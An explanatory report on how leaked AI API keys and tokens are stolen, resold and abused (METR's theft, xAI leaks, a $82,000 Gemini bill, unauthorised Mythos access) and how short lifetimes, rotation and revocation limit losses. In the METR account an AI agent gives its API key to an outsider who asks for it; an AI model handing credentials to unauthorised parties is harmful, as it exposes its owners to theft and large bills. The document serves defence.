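# Limiting the damage from leaked AI access credentials: short lifetimes, key rotation and split keys

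## What an AI access credential is and what it unlocks

An AI access credential is a secret or proof that makes a computer system grant access to an AI model or one of the model's restricted capabilities. The most familiar kind is the API key, a long random string that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic issues to a customer. The customer's software sends the key each time it uses a model through the company's application programming interface (API), the channel that programs use to reach the model. Cloud tokens and chatbot login sessions do the same job in other settings.

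Developers accidentally publish credentials in shared code, intruders steal them from computers, and some authorised users give them to friends or sell them. Since nobody can prevent every leak, engineers also try to limit the damage a leaked credential can do. They can make credentials expire soon after issue, or replace them regularly and disable the old ones. They can also split a credential into n pieces, called shares, under a threshold rule (t-of-n) that requires any t of the n shares to use it.

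### One request, from application to bill

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service chatbot on a hosted model, one that stays on the provider's servers. A shopper types a question into a web page, and the page passes it to the retailer's server, which holds the API key. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Authentication* recommends this arrangement because anyone who opens a web page can read a key in the page's code. The retailer's server then sends the question to the provider, with the key in a header, a labelled line that precedes the content of the request.

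The provider checks the key before running the model. Anthropic returns an authentication error if the key has expired. If the request is for a workspace (a subdivision of a customer's account) that the key's owner isn't allowed to use, Anthropic returns the same "not found" error as it would for a workspace that doesn't exist. If the key passes, the model runs and the provider charges the account behind the key. OpenAI counts usage against an organisation and a project within it, and includes a unique identifier for the request with each response, according to its *API Overview*.

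Two features of this exchange matter for leaks. First, the provider ordinarily checks the key but not the person or program that sent it. Second, the key is sent with every request, while a password would be sent once at login, so any program that builds, forwards or logs requests may hold a copy. AI agents, which are models that operate other software on a user's behalf, add more places where copies can be stored. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) trace how a single key pasted into an agent's chat can pass into the conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. They work for a company that sells a product to address this problem, and their paper presents a threat model without measuring how often each copy occurs.

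### Bearer credentials, lifetime, scope, rotation and revocation

A bearer credential works for anyone who holds a copy. The holder can use it from any machine and for anything it permits (Ganesan, 2026, *Agent Authenticator*, a design paper on credentials for AI agents). Ordinary API keys are bearer credentials, and so are many short-lived tokens. OpenAI, for example, accepts API keys and short-lived tokens in the same header. A token that lasts ten minutes is as useful to a thief as a permanent key until the token expires.

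A credential's lifetime is the time from its issue to its automatic expiry. Customers who create a key in Anthropic's web console can choose a lifetime of 3 hours, 1 day, 7 days, 30 days, a custom period or no expiry, but cannot change it afterwards. For much shorter lifetimes, a program needs a way to obtain new credentials without a human. Under workload identity federation, the program presents proof of identity from a system the customer already trusts, such as its cloud platform, to an issuing service, which checks the proof and returns a temporary access token. The longer-lived secret or identity that the program uses to obtain tokens is the root credential. According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, these tokens expire within minutes. The company also warns that a long-lived secret one step earlier in the chain can undermine the arrangement, because anyone who copies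 it can obtain new tokens at will.

A credential's scope is the set of models, operations and data that it allows its holder to use. An Anthropic customer can limit a key to one workspace or let it work in every workspace its owner can access. A personal key has one user's permissions and stops working when that user leaves the organisation. The older workspace keys don't belong to a particular user, and they keep working after the employee who created them leaves.

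Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one and disabling the old one. Anthropic recommends that a customer replacing a workspace key create the new key, install it wherever the software reads the old one, confirm that requests succeed, and only then delete the old key. Both keys work until the deletion, so a customer who skips that step leaves a leaked key usable.

The exposure window is the time during which a leaked credential still works for someone who should not have it. Revoking the credential, which means disabling it before it expires, ends the exposure window. Revocation can take only seconds, as OpenAI states it does for its API keys. Most of the delay comes earlier, while nobody knows of the leak or nobody acts on it. On 2 March 2025, GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for secrets, alerted an employee of the AI company xAI that he had published a working key.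 The key was still valid on 30 April, 59 days later, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025).

Taking down a published copy of a key does not shorten the time the key works either. That July, a US government employee, Marko Elez, published another xAI key in a code repository. KrebsOnSecurity's *DOGE Denizen Marko Elez Leaked API Key for xAI* (2025) reported that the repository was removed soon after a security consultant warned him, but the consultant found that the key still worked. Anyone who had copied it before then still had access.

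### Four things a credential can unlock

Some credentials give paid access to public models. A thief who steals one gets only what any customer could buy, but the victim pays the bill and the requests are made under the victim's identity. In March 2026, a thief stole a key of this kind from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. The loss from such a theft depends mostly on how fast charges can build up on the account and whether anything stops them.

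**Data stored with the provider.** Many customers store documents and conversations on the provider's servers for use in later requests. Anthropic warns in its *Files API* documentation that any key with access to a workspace can use every file there, regardless of who uploaded it. Someone with a key cannot download an uploaded file but can ask the model to summarise it, which may be just as bad if the file is a confidential report. They can also download files that the model produced with Anthropic's code-execution tool.

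OpenAI keeps responses from its main interface for at least 30 days by default. It keeps uploaded files, stored conversations and searchable document collections until the customer deletes them or, for files, until an expiry date set by the customer. Short key lifetimes limit how long an intruder can read this material, but even a key issued this morning may expose a file from last year. Revoking a key also cannot take back anything the intruder has already read.

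Some credentials unlock models that the public cannot use, or models with their safeguards off. An xAI key that leaked in spring 2025 gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, GitGuardian told KrebsOnSecurity. Some were unreleased, and some had apparently been trained on data from SpaceX or Tesla. People without authorisation have also used Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model. In such cases the size of the bill is a poor measure of the harm, because a few requests may be enough to reveal what an unreleased model can do, or to get help that the public version would refuse.

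METR (2026) sorts its data into four categories by sensitivity, and credentials appear in two of them. The less sensitive category holds API keys for public models. The more sensitive one holds keys to non-public models, to models without production safeguards (the filters and refusals that ordinary customers meet), or to hidden chain-of-thought (the reasoning that a model writes before its answer and that the provider conceals from customers).

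The same model can fall into either category. METR counts a public model as less sensitive even when the provider has agreed to retain none of METR's data, but counts a model as sensitive once the provider has disabled its safeguards or a government has restricted access to it. METR acknowledges that this scheme is simplified and that finer gradations exist, such as models that require identity checks. It also puts the outputs of sensitive models in the same category as the keys, which is sensible because outputs can leak even when no key is involved. In May 2026, METR found that some outputs of sensitive models were in a database that a flaw had left open to outsiders, though it believes no attacker read them.

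Under this classification, only the researchers who work on a non-public model's evaluation can send it requests or see its answers, according to METR's (2026) post on how it protects confidential information. METR's internal proxy, a server between the researchers and the model, checks authorisation on every request. A proxy that also holds the provider's key, so that callers never see it, is called a gateway.

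**The power to create more credentials.** METR's published scheme has no separate entry for administrative keys, which manage an account, but it should. OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* lists what an organisation's Admin keys can do, given the right permissions: create more Admin keys, add non-human accounts to a project, and invite new users. If a thief uses a stolen Admin key to make a second one, revoking the first does not disable the second. The exposure window stays open until the victim finds everything the stolen key created.

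Providers differ in how far they separate administrative access from the use of models. Mistral AI's *Admin API overview* states that a standard key never grants administrative access. OpenAI's *Managing Admin keys in Admin Console* states that Admin keys for a ChatGPT workspace can administer the workspace but cannot run a model.

Anthropic's rules are more mixed. According to its *Admin API*, this interface cannot create API keys and can only read, rename, enable or disable existing ones. Yet it can invite a new member or raise an existing member to a role that may create keys. It also accepts a personal key that its owner has not confined to one workspace, with all the owner's permissions, so an administrator's ordinary-looking key may both run models and manage the organisation. On the company's developer platform, every dedicated Admin key has full access to all the functions that accept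 such keys, according to Anthropic's *Create an Admin API key*. Customers of its enterprise product can choose narrower scopes, but one of these allows the holder to read employees' chats and files, and another to delete them.

### Keys to the model itself

All the credentials described so far depend on a server that can refuse the next request. Two other kinds of key depend less on a server, or not at all. The first decrypts stored weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A company may encrypt its weights and release the decryption key only to the machines that run the model. Someone who obtains both the encrypted file and the key can run the model on other hardware for as long as they like. Changing the key afterwards protects new copies of the file but not the stolen one.

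The second is the capability key, a secret that switches on restricted abilities inside a model. The developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download but gives the key only to approved users. The user's computer checks the key, so the developer has no server where it can count requests, enforce an expiry date or block a leaked key.

### Three ways access escapes

How much any of the protective measures can achieve depends on how the outsider got in.

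In the simplest case, the outsider copies a key once from public code, a log file or a chat history and has no further connection to the victim. There are many such keys. Ganesan cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets of all kinds in public code on GitHub in 2025, with leaks of AI-service secrets up 81 per cent. Such figures measure exposure, not abuse. Kenney and colleagues note of an earlier GitGuardian count that finding a secret does not show that it still worked or that anyone exploited it. Expiry and replacement work against a one-off copy because the copied key stops working and its holder has no way to get the next one.

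An intruder who stays on the machine is harder to shut out. The intruder can read each new credential the victim's software receives, and the root credential may be on the same disk. The intruder may not even need to copy a credential. Ganesan considers malicious code that runs beside an AI agent with the same user's privileges. If the keys are in secure hardware, the code cannot extract them, but it can still submit requests for the hardware's software to approve. His design would refuse any program that it had not launched itself. He concedes that this check is weaker on systems that cannot reliably tell which program started which, and he has not yet built a full implementation. In the March theft, the attacker both copied METR's key and set up lasting access to the machine it came from, so replacing the key without cleaning the machine would have exposed the new key.

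Identity checks and key rotation do not stop an authorised user who shares access willingly. The user passes the identity check, receives each new credential on schedule, and can forward it within seconds. The user can also keep the credential and submit the outsider's requests personally, which leaves no leaked credential for a scanner to find. OpenAI tells customers not to share their keys, but this rule does not physically prevent sharing. Technical designs tend not to address the problem. Ganesan, for example, excludes human approvers who knowingly approve harmful actions from his analysis. The remaining options are to limit how much any one user can reach, watch for patterns of use that do not fit one person, and tie each credential to a named individual who has something to lose by sharing it.

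## How leaked AI credentials have been used

How much a short lifetime or fast revocation helps depends on how soon a thief uses a leaked credential, how quickly the losses mount and how long the owner takes to notice. A few victims have described their experiences. Most of the other evidence comes from companies that sell security products or investigate break-ins for a fee. These companies see many cases, but they choose which ones to publish, and alarming cases help them win customers.

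### METR's key: three weeks and $600,000

The theft from METR in March 2026 is unusually well documented because METR published its own account. One of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through a web application written largely by an AI model. The application was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw silently disabled it, so anyone on the internet could get in for several days. METR suspects that the attacker was searching newly registered websites for exposed AI keys. The attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, and the agent supplied it.

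The key gave access only to public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, or roughly $29,000 a day. METR lost no money because the models' developer had donated the credits. The donation was also one reason nobody noticed the usage, since METR received no bill that could have exceeded a budget. METR also had no way at the time to set a spending limit on this kind of key.

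Heavy use did not look suspicious either, since METR regularly runs large evaluations. Its staff were used to error messages about rate limits (caps on how many requests a customer may send in a given period), and many of those messages were spurious. Not all users of METR's internal dashboard could see the requests that the provider had rejected for exceeding a limit.

The theft ended after METR's staff realised that the extra usage did not come from any evaluation. They traced it to the researcher's server, cut off all the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the server and wiped the researcher's laptop. METR says it revoked access as soon as it found the source, so almost all of the three weeks passed before it noticed the problem. It has since added spending alerts to keys where it can and shortened the lifetimes of its credentials.

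In a second episode, METR received a tip in early May that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. It shut down nearly all its public-facing services and suspended its own staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone.

### An $82,000 bill in two days

The company of three developers in Mexico usually spent about $180 a month on AI services. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that between 11 and 12 February 2026, someone used the company's Google key to run up a bill of $82,314.44, mostly on the text and image versions of Gemini 3 Pro. The charges averaged about $1,700 an hour, compared with the usual 25 cents.

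The developers deleted the exposed keys, disabled access to Gemini and turned on two-factor authentication. They found the problem far sooner than METR did, but still feared that paying even a third of the bill could make them insolvent. A Google representative responded that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials, and the developers said Google had not offered to reduce the bill.

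This account rests largely on one developer's Reddit post. Accounts conflict on whether the team had uploaded the key to a public repository, and the developers dispute that they knowingly exposed it. Nobody has established when the key leaked, so the case shows how quickly money was lost but not how soon after the leak the key was first used. The developer who wrote the post argued that providers should automatically halt or verify charges when usage jumps this far above normal.

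### Faster losses on company accounts

Larger customers can lose money much faster. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), a report by Google's threat intelligence group and its incident-response business, Mandiant, is about "LLMjacking", the hijacking of someone else's access to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind chatbots. In 2026 Mandiant responded to several such thefts at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* reports that some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a single day, and that some bills reached $1 million before the attackers lost access.

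In the fastest of these cases, a thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours, or at least 17 calls a second. Help Net Security puts the victim's costs at nearly $1 million. If the whole bill came from those eight hours, the victim lost about $125,000 an hour, or roughly $2 a call. That is high, though a very long prompt to an expensive model can cost as much. Part of the bill may also have built up outside the eight hours, since Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026), by a reporter who attended a Google briefing in Warsaw, gives the number of calls and the cost separately.

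Companies that do not use AI models can also be victims. In several of the incidents that Mandiant investigated, attackers used stolen credentials to switch on AI services that the customer had turned off or never enabled. Such a company may have nobody watching for charges from a service it does not use.

CrowdStrike, another security vendor, described a similar case from May 2026. The thief had a long-term key to a cloud account but at first could not use it to run any models. According to Business Standard (2026), the thief obtained temporary credentials, gained wider permissions, completed the provider's requirements for model access and then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Nobody can read an alert, confirm it and disable a key that quickly, so only an automatic limit could have stopped the first burst.

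### The market for stolen access

Few thieves could use 500,000 model calls in a working day themselves, but they can sell them. Google's researchers found that one group often breaks into a company while another runs an "LLM mixer", the researchers' term for a service that pools stolen access and resells it to subscribers. The thief who made the 500,000 calls was supplying a mixer called Jet Night, which sold an unlimited plan for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250, and the researchers believe that Jet Night's price could be profitable only with stolen keys.

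Unit 42, the research and incident-response arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, calls similar businesses "transfer stations". Many of them advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. A customer buys credits anonymously and sends requests to the station's server, a gateway that forwards each one to the real provider using a working key from its pool. Many of these keys are stolen. Many customers are developers looking for cheap access. Unit 42 suggests that states may also use transfer stations to train their own models cheaply on the outputs of leading ones.

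A transfer station already has paying customers when it receives a new key, which helps explain why losses start so quickly. Unit 42 has handled cases in which attackers connected an exposed credential to a station within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before the victim discovered and stopped them. Unit 42 does not say how long the victims took to do so. One of these victims may be the company in Google's case, since the amounts are similar and neither account names the victim.

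Revoking stolen keys hurts the resellers. Jet Night has announced several outages to its customers on Telegram, and Google's researchers think this was probably because victims had found the break-ins and revoked the keys. A reseller with many keys can easily replace a revoked one, but this is harder for a service that depends on a few large victims.

Attackers who obtain a privileged developer account can delay discovery. According to Unit 42, they can create new keys, remove billing limits and disable usage alerts and logs. Google's researchers also found that intruders had created extra accounts to keep their access, and had disguised one as an internal tool for reducing bills. A victim who relies on the provider's alerts may therefore not discover the intrusion until the invoice arrives.

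Demand for AI accounts on criminal forums appears to be growing. Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence group told reporters in Warsaw that his team had seen only a few such incidents at the start of 2026. He said buyers on the forums pay little for a private person's account but will pay for a company's. Infor.pl also cites a Google report from September that found average prices for AI accounts on these forums had more than doubled during the year.

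Some buyers use stolen AI access for cheap programming help, but others use it to look for weaknesses in other people's computer systems. One seller on a criminal forum offers MONST3R-AI, a tool that uses AI models to do this. The buyer supplies stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, and the keys' owners pay for the scans. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* describes the tool using research by Bitsight, a security vendor that followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify this.

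In an older trade, criminals used stolen cloud credentials to run sexual role-play chatbots, some of which produced scenarios of child sexual exploitation. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reported that the security company Permiso investigated thefts from several customers of Amazon's cloud and found that none of them had turned on full logging of model use. Amazon's default logs leave out prompts and answers, so these victims could see that someone had used their accounts but had no record of what the models had written.

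### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, access to Claude Mythos Preview. It considered the model so capable of finding security flaws that it wanted these companies to strengthen their defences first. On the day of the announcement, a handful of people in a private Discord group gained access without authorisation. Nobody has reported a bill for their use. Bloomberg broke the story, and *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises its findings.

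One member of the group was an Anthropic contractor. The group combined the contractor's access with information from an earlier data leak at Mercor, an AI training company, to guess the model's online location. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that they used the contractor's credentials. The group had used the model continuously since its launch and still had access when Bloomberg reported on them later that month.

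Bloomberg's source said the group built simple websites with Mythos and did not use it for cyberattacks, but could also access several other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic confirmed neither claim. It said it was investigating possible access through one of its outside vendors and had no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

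When VKTR covered the case, Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had revoked their access or whether they had used the model's offensive capabilities. The company does not appear to have published its conclusions since. Without those conclusions, outsiders cannot tell how long the exposure window lasted or what closed it.

The right defence depends on the missing details. If the group relied on the contractor's login, a shorter credential lifetime would have made little difference, because the contractor could have logged in again. If anyone already inside the vendor's systems could reach the model just by knowing its location, the weak point was the permission check, and no credential needed to leak. David Lindner, chief information security officer at the security company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably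 had access, which made some kind of leak nearly inevitable.

### How soon thieves try a credential

Researchers can leak credentials on purpose to measure how soon someone uses them. Many use canary credentials, decoys that give access to nothing valuable and alert their owner when someone tries them. Published times range from ten seconds to several hours, partly because researchers start timing at different moments.

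Researchers at Entro, a company that sells protection for machine credentials, published working Amazon cloud keys on the code-sharing site GitHub, the text-sharing site Pastebin and developer forums on Reddit. Cabra, the company's director of product marketing, reports in *LLMjacking in the Wild* that strangers first tried the keys an average of 17 minutes after publication, and nine minutes at the fastest. Cabra does not state how many keys Entro leaked, so the average may rest on only a few.

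In the first attempts, thieves only looked at the account. One checked how much it was spending, and another listed the models it offered. Hundreds of attempts to run models followed, but all failed because Entro had restricted the keys' permissions. The 17 minutes therefore measure how soon someone looked at the account. Charges on a real account would have begun somewhat later.

A provider can sometimes respond to a leak on its own. SC Media reported that when Permiso ran a similar experiment in June 2024, Amazon detected the leaked key and notified Permiso. Such a notice helps only if someone acts on it, and no one did for weeks after the first xAI leak.

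Two other experiments measured the delay from the moment a thief collected the credential and found much shorter times. A security researcher who writes under the name hrbrmstr runs decoy servers that give canary credentials to anyone who looks for them. On 29 August 2026 a visitor took 17 sets, and within ten seconds someone tried to use them on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. The delay was the same with a different machine on 3 September. hrbrmstr (2026) notes in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* that the visitor asked for Amazon's cheapest text-generating model, perhaps to test whether the credentials were worth selling. The servers gave out 52 sets of credentials in six days, possibly to a single operator, so the sample is narrow.

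CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) describes a slightly broader experiment. Over five days in May 2026, six apparently independent operations took Amazon credentials from a decoy AI server, and most of the credentials were used in under 90 seconds. Both experiments show that thieves can use a key almost as soon as they find it, but not how long a leaked key goes undiscovered, because the decoys were easy to find. hrbrmstr points out that if a key leaks at nine in the morning and its owner replaces keys every night, the thief has a working credential for most of a day.

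The first use of a leaked key can also be hard to detect. One group in Google's report tested keys from public code with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts. An owner who watches only for large charges would not notice the theft until heavy use began.

Some thieves do not need a credential because the owner has left an AI server open. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, by the security vendor Pillar Security, found that a reselling operation called silver.inc tested such servers two to eight hours, on average, after public scanning activity. These times are not comparable with Entro's figures in minutes, which are for leaked keys rather than unprotected servers.

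### Secrets hidden in two million prompts

People and AI agents sometimes include passwords or keys in the text they send to a model. That text may pass through resellers and hosting companies, where customers have little chance of seeing a leak. HD Moore, chief research officer at the security vendor Dragos, studied these leaks with a team that sent nearly two million requests containing traceable secrets between July and November 2026. The secrets included web links and canary keys for Amazon's cloud. Each went into one request to one provider, so that any later use could be traced to its route. The team also sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and compared which routes led to misuse, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, a summary of reporting by Ars Technica.

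Moore found signs that intruders had compromised at least three hosting providers. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that in the most serious case, thieves took a couple of hundred of the Amazon keys, tested some within hours and later made tens of thousands of calls with them. They tried to switch on AI models in the test accounts and added their own users to keep their access. Some of the stolen text came from requests that a provider had rejected before they reached a model, so Moore concluded that it was copied where requests enter the provider's systems.

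Other secrets resurfaced much later, including a link that someone in China opened 24 days after Moore had sent it, according to Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers*. A customer who stops checking for misuse a week after a suspected leak could miss a case like this.

The count of stolen keys, a couple of hundred out of nearly two million requests, is not a rate of leakage, because many of the requests carried links instead of keys and a thief may hold copies without trying them. Moore's design also tracked secrets inside the prompts, whereas the credential used to bill a request is sent separately, in its header. The results apply most directly to agents that paste keys into their own conversations, the problem that Kenney and colleagues describe.

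### The supply of leaked keys

GitGuardian's survey of public code on GitHub found growth in leaked AI-service secrets, though Ganesan gives no absolute number for them. The survey also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Of these, 2,117 were valid, or about 9 per cent. GitGuardian sells secret-detection software, but its count is more useful than a bare total because it separates valid secrets from invalid ones. The 9 per cent figure applies only to these configuration files and does not show how long a typical AI key keeps working after it leaks.

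### Times and rates compared

For METR and the Mexican company, the daily rates in the table are the total loss divided by the duration, so the actual rate may have been higher at times. A dash marks a figure that is missing or does not apply to an experiment with bait.

| Case or experiment | Time to first use | Rate of loss | Time to detection | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's key, March 2026 | Within several days of exposure | About $29,000 a day | Three weeks | METR, the victim |
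| Mexican company, February 2026 | Unknown | About $41,000 a day | About two days | Maruccia, from a victim's post |
| Jet Night's supplier, 2026 | — | Over 500,000 calls in under eight hours; nearly $1 million, possibly over a longer period | — | Help Net Security, from Google (vendor) |
| Other Mandiant cases, 2026 | — | Over $100,000 a day in some cases | — | Help Net Security, from Google (vendor) |
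| Transfer-station cases | Minutes | Nearly $1 million before containment, duration unknown | — | Unit 42 (vendor) |
| CrowdStrike's case, May 2026 | — | Nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes | — | Business Standard, from CrowdStrike (vendor) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Day of the announcement | No bill reported | Unknown; use continued until at least Bloomberg's report | Quiroz-Gutierrez, from Bloomberg |
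| Entro's leaked keys | 17 minutes after publication on average, 9 at the fastest | — | — | Cabra (vendor) |
| Decoy servers, August–September 2026 | Ten seconds after theft | — | — | hrbrmstr, a researcher |
| Decoy AI server, May 2026 | Mostly under 90 seconds after theft | — | — | CyberDesserts |
| Secrets in prompts, July–November 2026 | Within hours of the request for some keys | — | — | Cybernews, from Dragos (vendor) |

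## Calculating how much damage a leak can do

The cost of a leak depends on how fast the thief spends and how long the credential keeps working. The formulas below use both to estimate the loss for a credential of any lifetime. They are simple arithmetic and don't come from a published source, but the rates of loss come from the thefts already described.

### The loss formula

Suppose a thief's use of a leaked credential costs its owner r dollars an hour. A leaked key costs nothing until someone uses it, so only part of the exposure window counts. That usable part begins with the first misuse and ends when the credential expires or the owner revokes it, whichever comes first. If it lasts W hours, then:

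loss = r × W, up to any spending cap

According to Unit 42, many providers don't cap an account's usage, to avoid interrupting customers' work, and they add up the charges once per billing cycle. On such an account, the charges from a leaked credential continue until it stops working or the thief stops using it.

Suppose the credential has a lifetime T and is equally likely to leak at any moment during that lifetime. If the thief starts using it at once, the average usable window is T/2.

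Often the thief needs some time, d, to find the credential and try it. Credentials that leak in the last d of their lifetime expire before anyone misuses them, so only a fraction (T − d)/T of leaks cause any loss. In those cases the usable window can be anything from zero to T − d, and averages (T − d)/2. Multiplying the fraction by the average window and by the rate of loss gives:

expected loss = r(T − d)² / (2T) if d is less than T, and zero otherwise

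This is the average over many leaks, and a single leak can do much more damage. A credential that leaks when it is issued has its full lifetime left, so a thief who takes it immediately gets T instead of T/2. This can happen if a program writes each new token to a public log on receipt, or if a developer creates a key and pastes it straight into public code. The assumption that theft happens at a random moment fits better when its timing is unrelated to the time of issue, for example when someone copies an old log file. A week's log of 15-minute tokens, issued one after another, would contain 672 of them, but at most one would still work.

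### How the delay before misuse changes the result

In Entro's experiment, strangers first tried leaked cloud keys an average of 17 minutes after publication. The table applies that delay to four credential lifetimes. The last column gives the chance that the credential still works when the thief first tries it.

| Lifetime | Average usable window, no delay | Average usable window, 17-minute delay | Chance that it still works after 17 minutes |
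|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | None | 0% |
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 2.8 minutes | 43% |
| One hour | 30 minutes | 15.4 minutes | 72% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 11 hours 43 minutes | 99% |

If thieves need 17 minutes to start using a leaked credential, that delay roughly halves the average window of a one-hour credential but barely changes that of a 24-hour one. Shortening a lifetime therefore helps most when the new lifetime is close to the time thieves need. Cutting it from an hour to 30 minutes reduces the expected loss by more than 80 per cent with the 17-minute delay, compared with 50 per cent if there is no delay.

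The zero for 15-minute credentials is too optimistic, because 17 minutes is an average. The fastest stranger in Entro's experiment took nine minutes, and at that speed a 15-minute credential has an average usable window of 1.2 minutes. A thief who takes a credential directly from a server may need only seconds, as the decoy experiments found, in which case the delay d is close to zero. However, the delay before the owner loses money is longer than 17 minutes, because the first calls that Cabra describes did not run any models.

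### Expected losses in dollars

The next table shows average losses if the thief starts at once. It includes an estimate cited by Cabra that an undetected attacker could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

| Source of the rate | Rate of loss | 15-minute credential | One-hour credential | 12-hour credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's stolen key | About $1,200 an hour | $150 | $600 | $7,100 |
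| Mexican company's stolen key | About $1,700 an hour | $210 | $860 | $10,300 |
| Estimate cited by Cabra | About $1,900 an hour | $240 | $960 | $11,500 |
| Jet Night's supplier | About $125,000 an hour | $15,600 | $62,500 | $667,000 |

At the average rate of the two-day theft reported in Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026), a thief would run up the Mexican company's usual monthly bill of $180 in just over six minutes. Even a stolen credential that expired after 15 minutes would, on average, have cost the company more than it normally spends in a month.

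Calculating the $667,000 figure takes another step, because a 12-hour credential could outlast the eight-hour theft. If something other than expiry stops a theft after c hours, and c is shorter than the credential's lifetime T, the average usable window with no delay is c(1 − c/(2T)). For a 12-hour credential and an eight-hour theft, that is 5 hours 20 minutes. In a third of cases, the credential would have at least eight hours left when it leaked, and the owner would lose the full $1 million.

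The same formula shows that expiry greatly reduces the loss only when it comes well before the owner would have noticed the theft. If a thief copied a key once and used it at the rate in METR's case until the key expired or the owner noticed after three weeks, as METR did, the average loss would be about $530,000 with a 90-day key, only 12 per cent less than with a key that never expires. The average would be about $100,000 with a seven-day key and about $14,000 with a one-day key.

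An owner can also calculate a credential's lifetime from the loss they can tolerate. If the thief starts at once, a lifetime of 2B/r gives an average loss of B dollars. To keep the average at $1,000, a credential could last about 1 hour 40 minutes at METR's rate but only 58 seconds at the rate for Jet Night's supplier. Software that relies on 58-second credentials would stop working within a minute if the service issuing them failed.

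### How reliable the rates are

The rate for Jet Night's supplier works out at about $2 a call, which is probably near the top of the range. Unit 42 reports that transfer stations can make tens of millions of calls a day at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, or at most about ten cents a call. At ten cents, 500,000 calls would cost $50,000, and the average loss from a leaked one-hour credential would be about $3,100 instead of $62,500.

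TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* claims that costs can rise even faster, reaching six figures in six minutes, or at least $1 million an hour. The passages it quotes from Google's report don't support this. They describe charges of more than $100,000 that built up "quickly", and a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* gives the period as a single day.

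Thieves also don't spend at a constant rate. According to Shivam in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, the two-minute burst of nearly 200,000 requests in CrowdStrike's case ended only when the provider's rate limit took effect. CrowdStrike did not publish the bill. If every request had succeeded, the burst would have cost about $2,000 at one cent a request, or $400,000 at $2. A credential with a 15-minute lifetime would usually not have expired in time to interrupt it. When most of the loss comes in the first few minutes, the formula underestimates the damage a short-lived credential can do.

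### An intruder who stays

The formula assumes that a thief who copies one credential cannot get the next, but an intruder who remains on the victim's machine can.

Van Dijk and colleagues introduced FlipIt, a game that models a similar contest. A defender and an attacker compete for control of one resource, and either can take it at any time by paying for a move. Neither can tell who controls it without moving. *QFlip* (2019), a later paper on strategies for the game, notes that van Dijk and colleagues also applied it to managing passwords and keys.

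In the version that *BG-FlipIn* (2025) uses, both players move at regular intervals from a random starting point. If the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, the attacker is in control for an average share of the time equal to the attacker's rate of moves divided by twice the defender's. Suppose an owner replaces a key every hour and a thief steals it once a day. On average, the thief has a working key for 1/48 of the time, or half an hour a day, which matches the T/2 in the formula above. If the thief steals every new key, also at random moments, that share rises to half. Replacing the key every 15 minutes would not reduce it if the thief still stole every key.

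Frequent replacement therefore works only if stealing a key again is hard. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) models a contest between attacker and defender, with key rotation as an example. The attacker can tell with almost no effort that a key has expired but must work to steal the new one, and both sides are limited in how often they can act. An intruder already on the machine may need almost no effort to steal each new key. If malicious software takes ten seconds to pick up each new 15-minute credential, the intruder has a working one 99 per cent of the time. The loss is then close to r multiplied by the length of the stay, and the credential's lifetime hardly affects it.

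METR's attacker could have kept returning for new credentials, having added an SSH key, a credential for logging in to a server remotely, to the researcher's machine. At METR's rate, a single copy of a one-hour credential would have cost about $600 on average. By collecting a new one every hour for three weeks, the attacker could still have used nearly the full $600,000, about a thousand times as much. METR does not report that the attacker went back for another API key, and the attacker didn't need one while the first still worked.

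Short-lived credentials would still have helped somewhat in that case. The attacker would have had to keep returning to the server or leave software running there, and METR might have noticed either. Once METR shut the server down, the last stolen credential would have expired within an hour, even if nobody remembered to revoke it.

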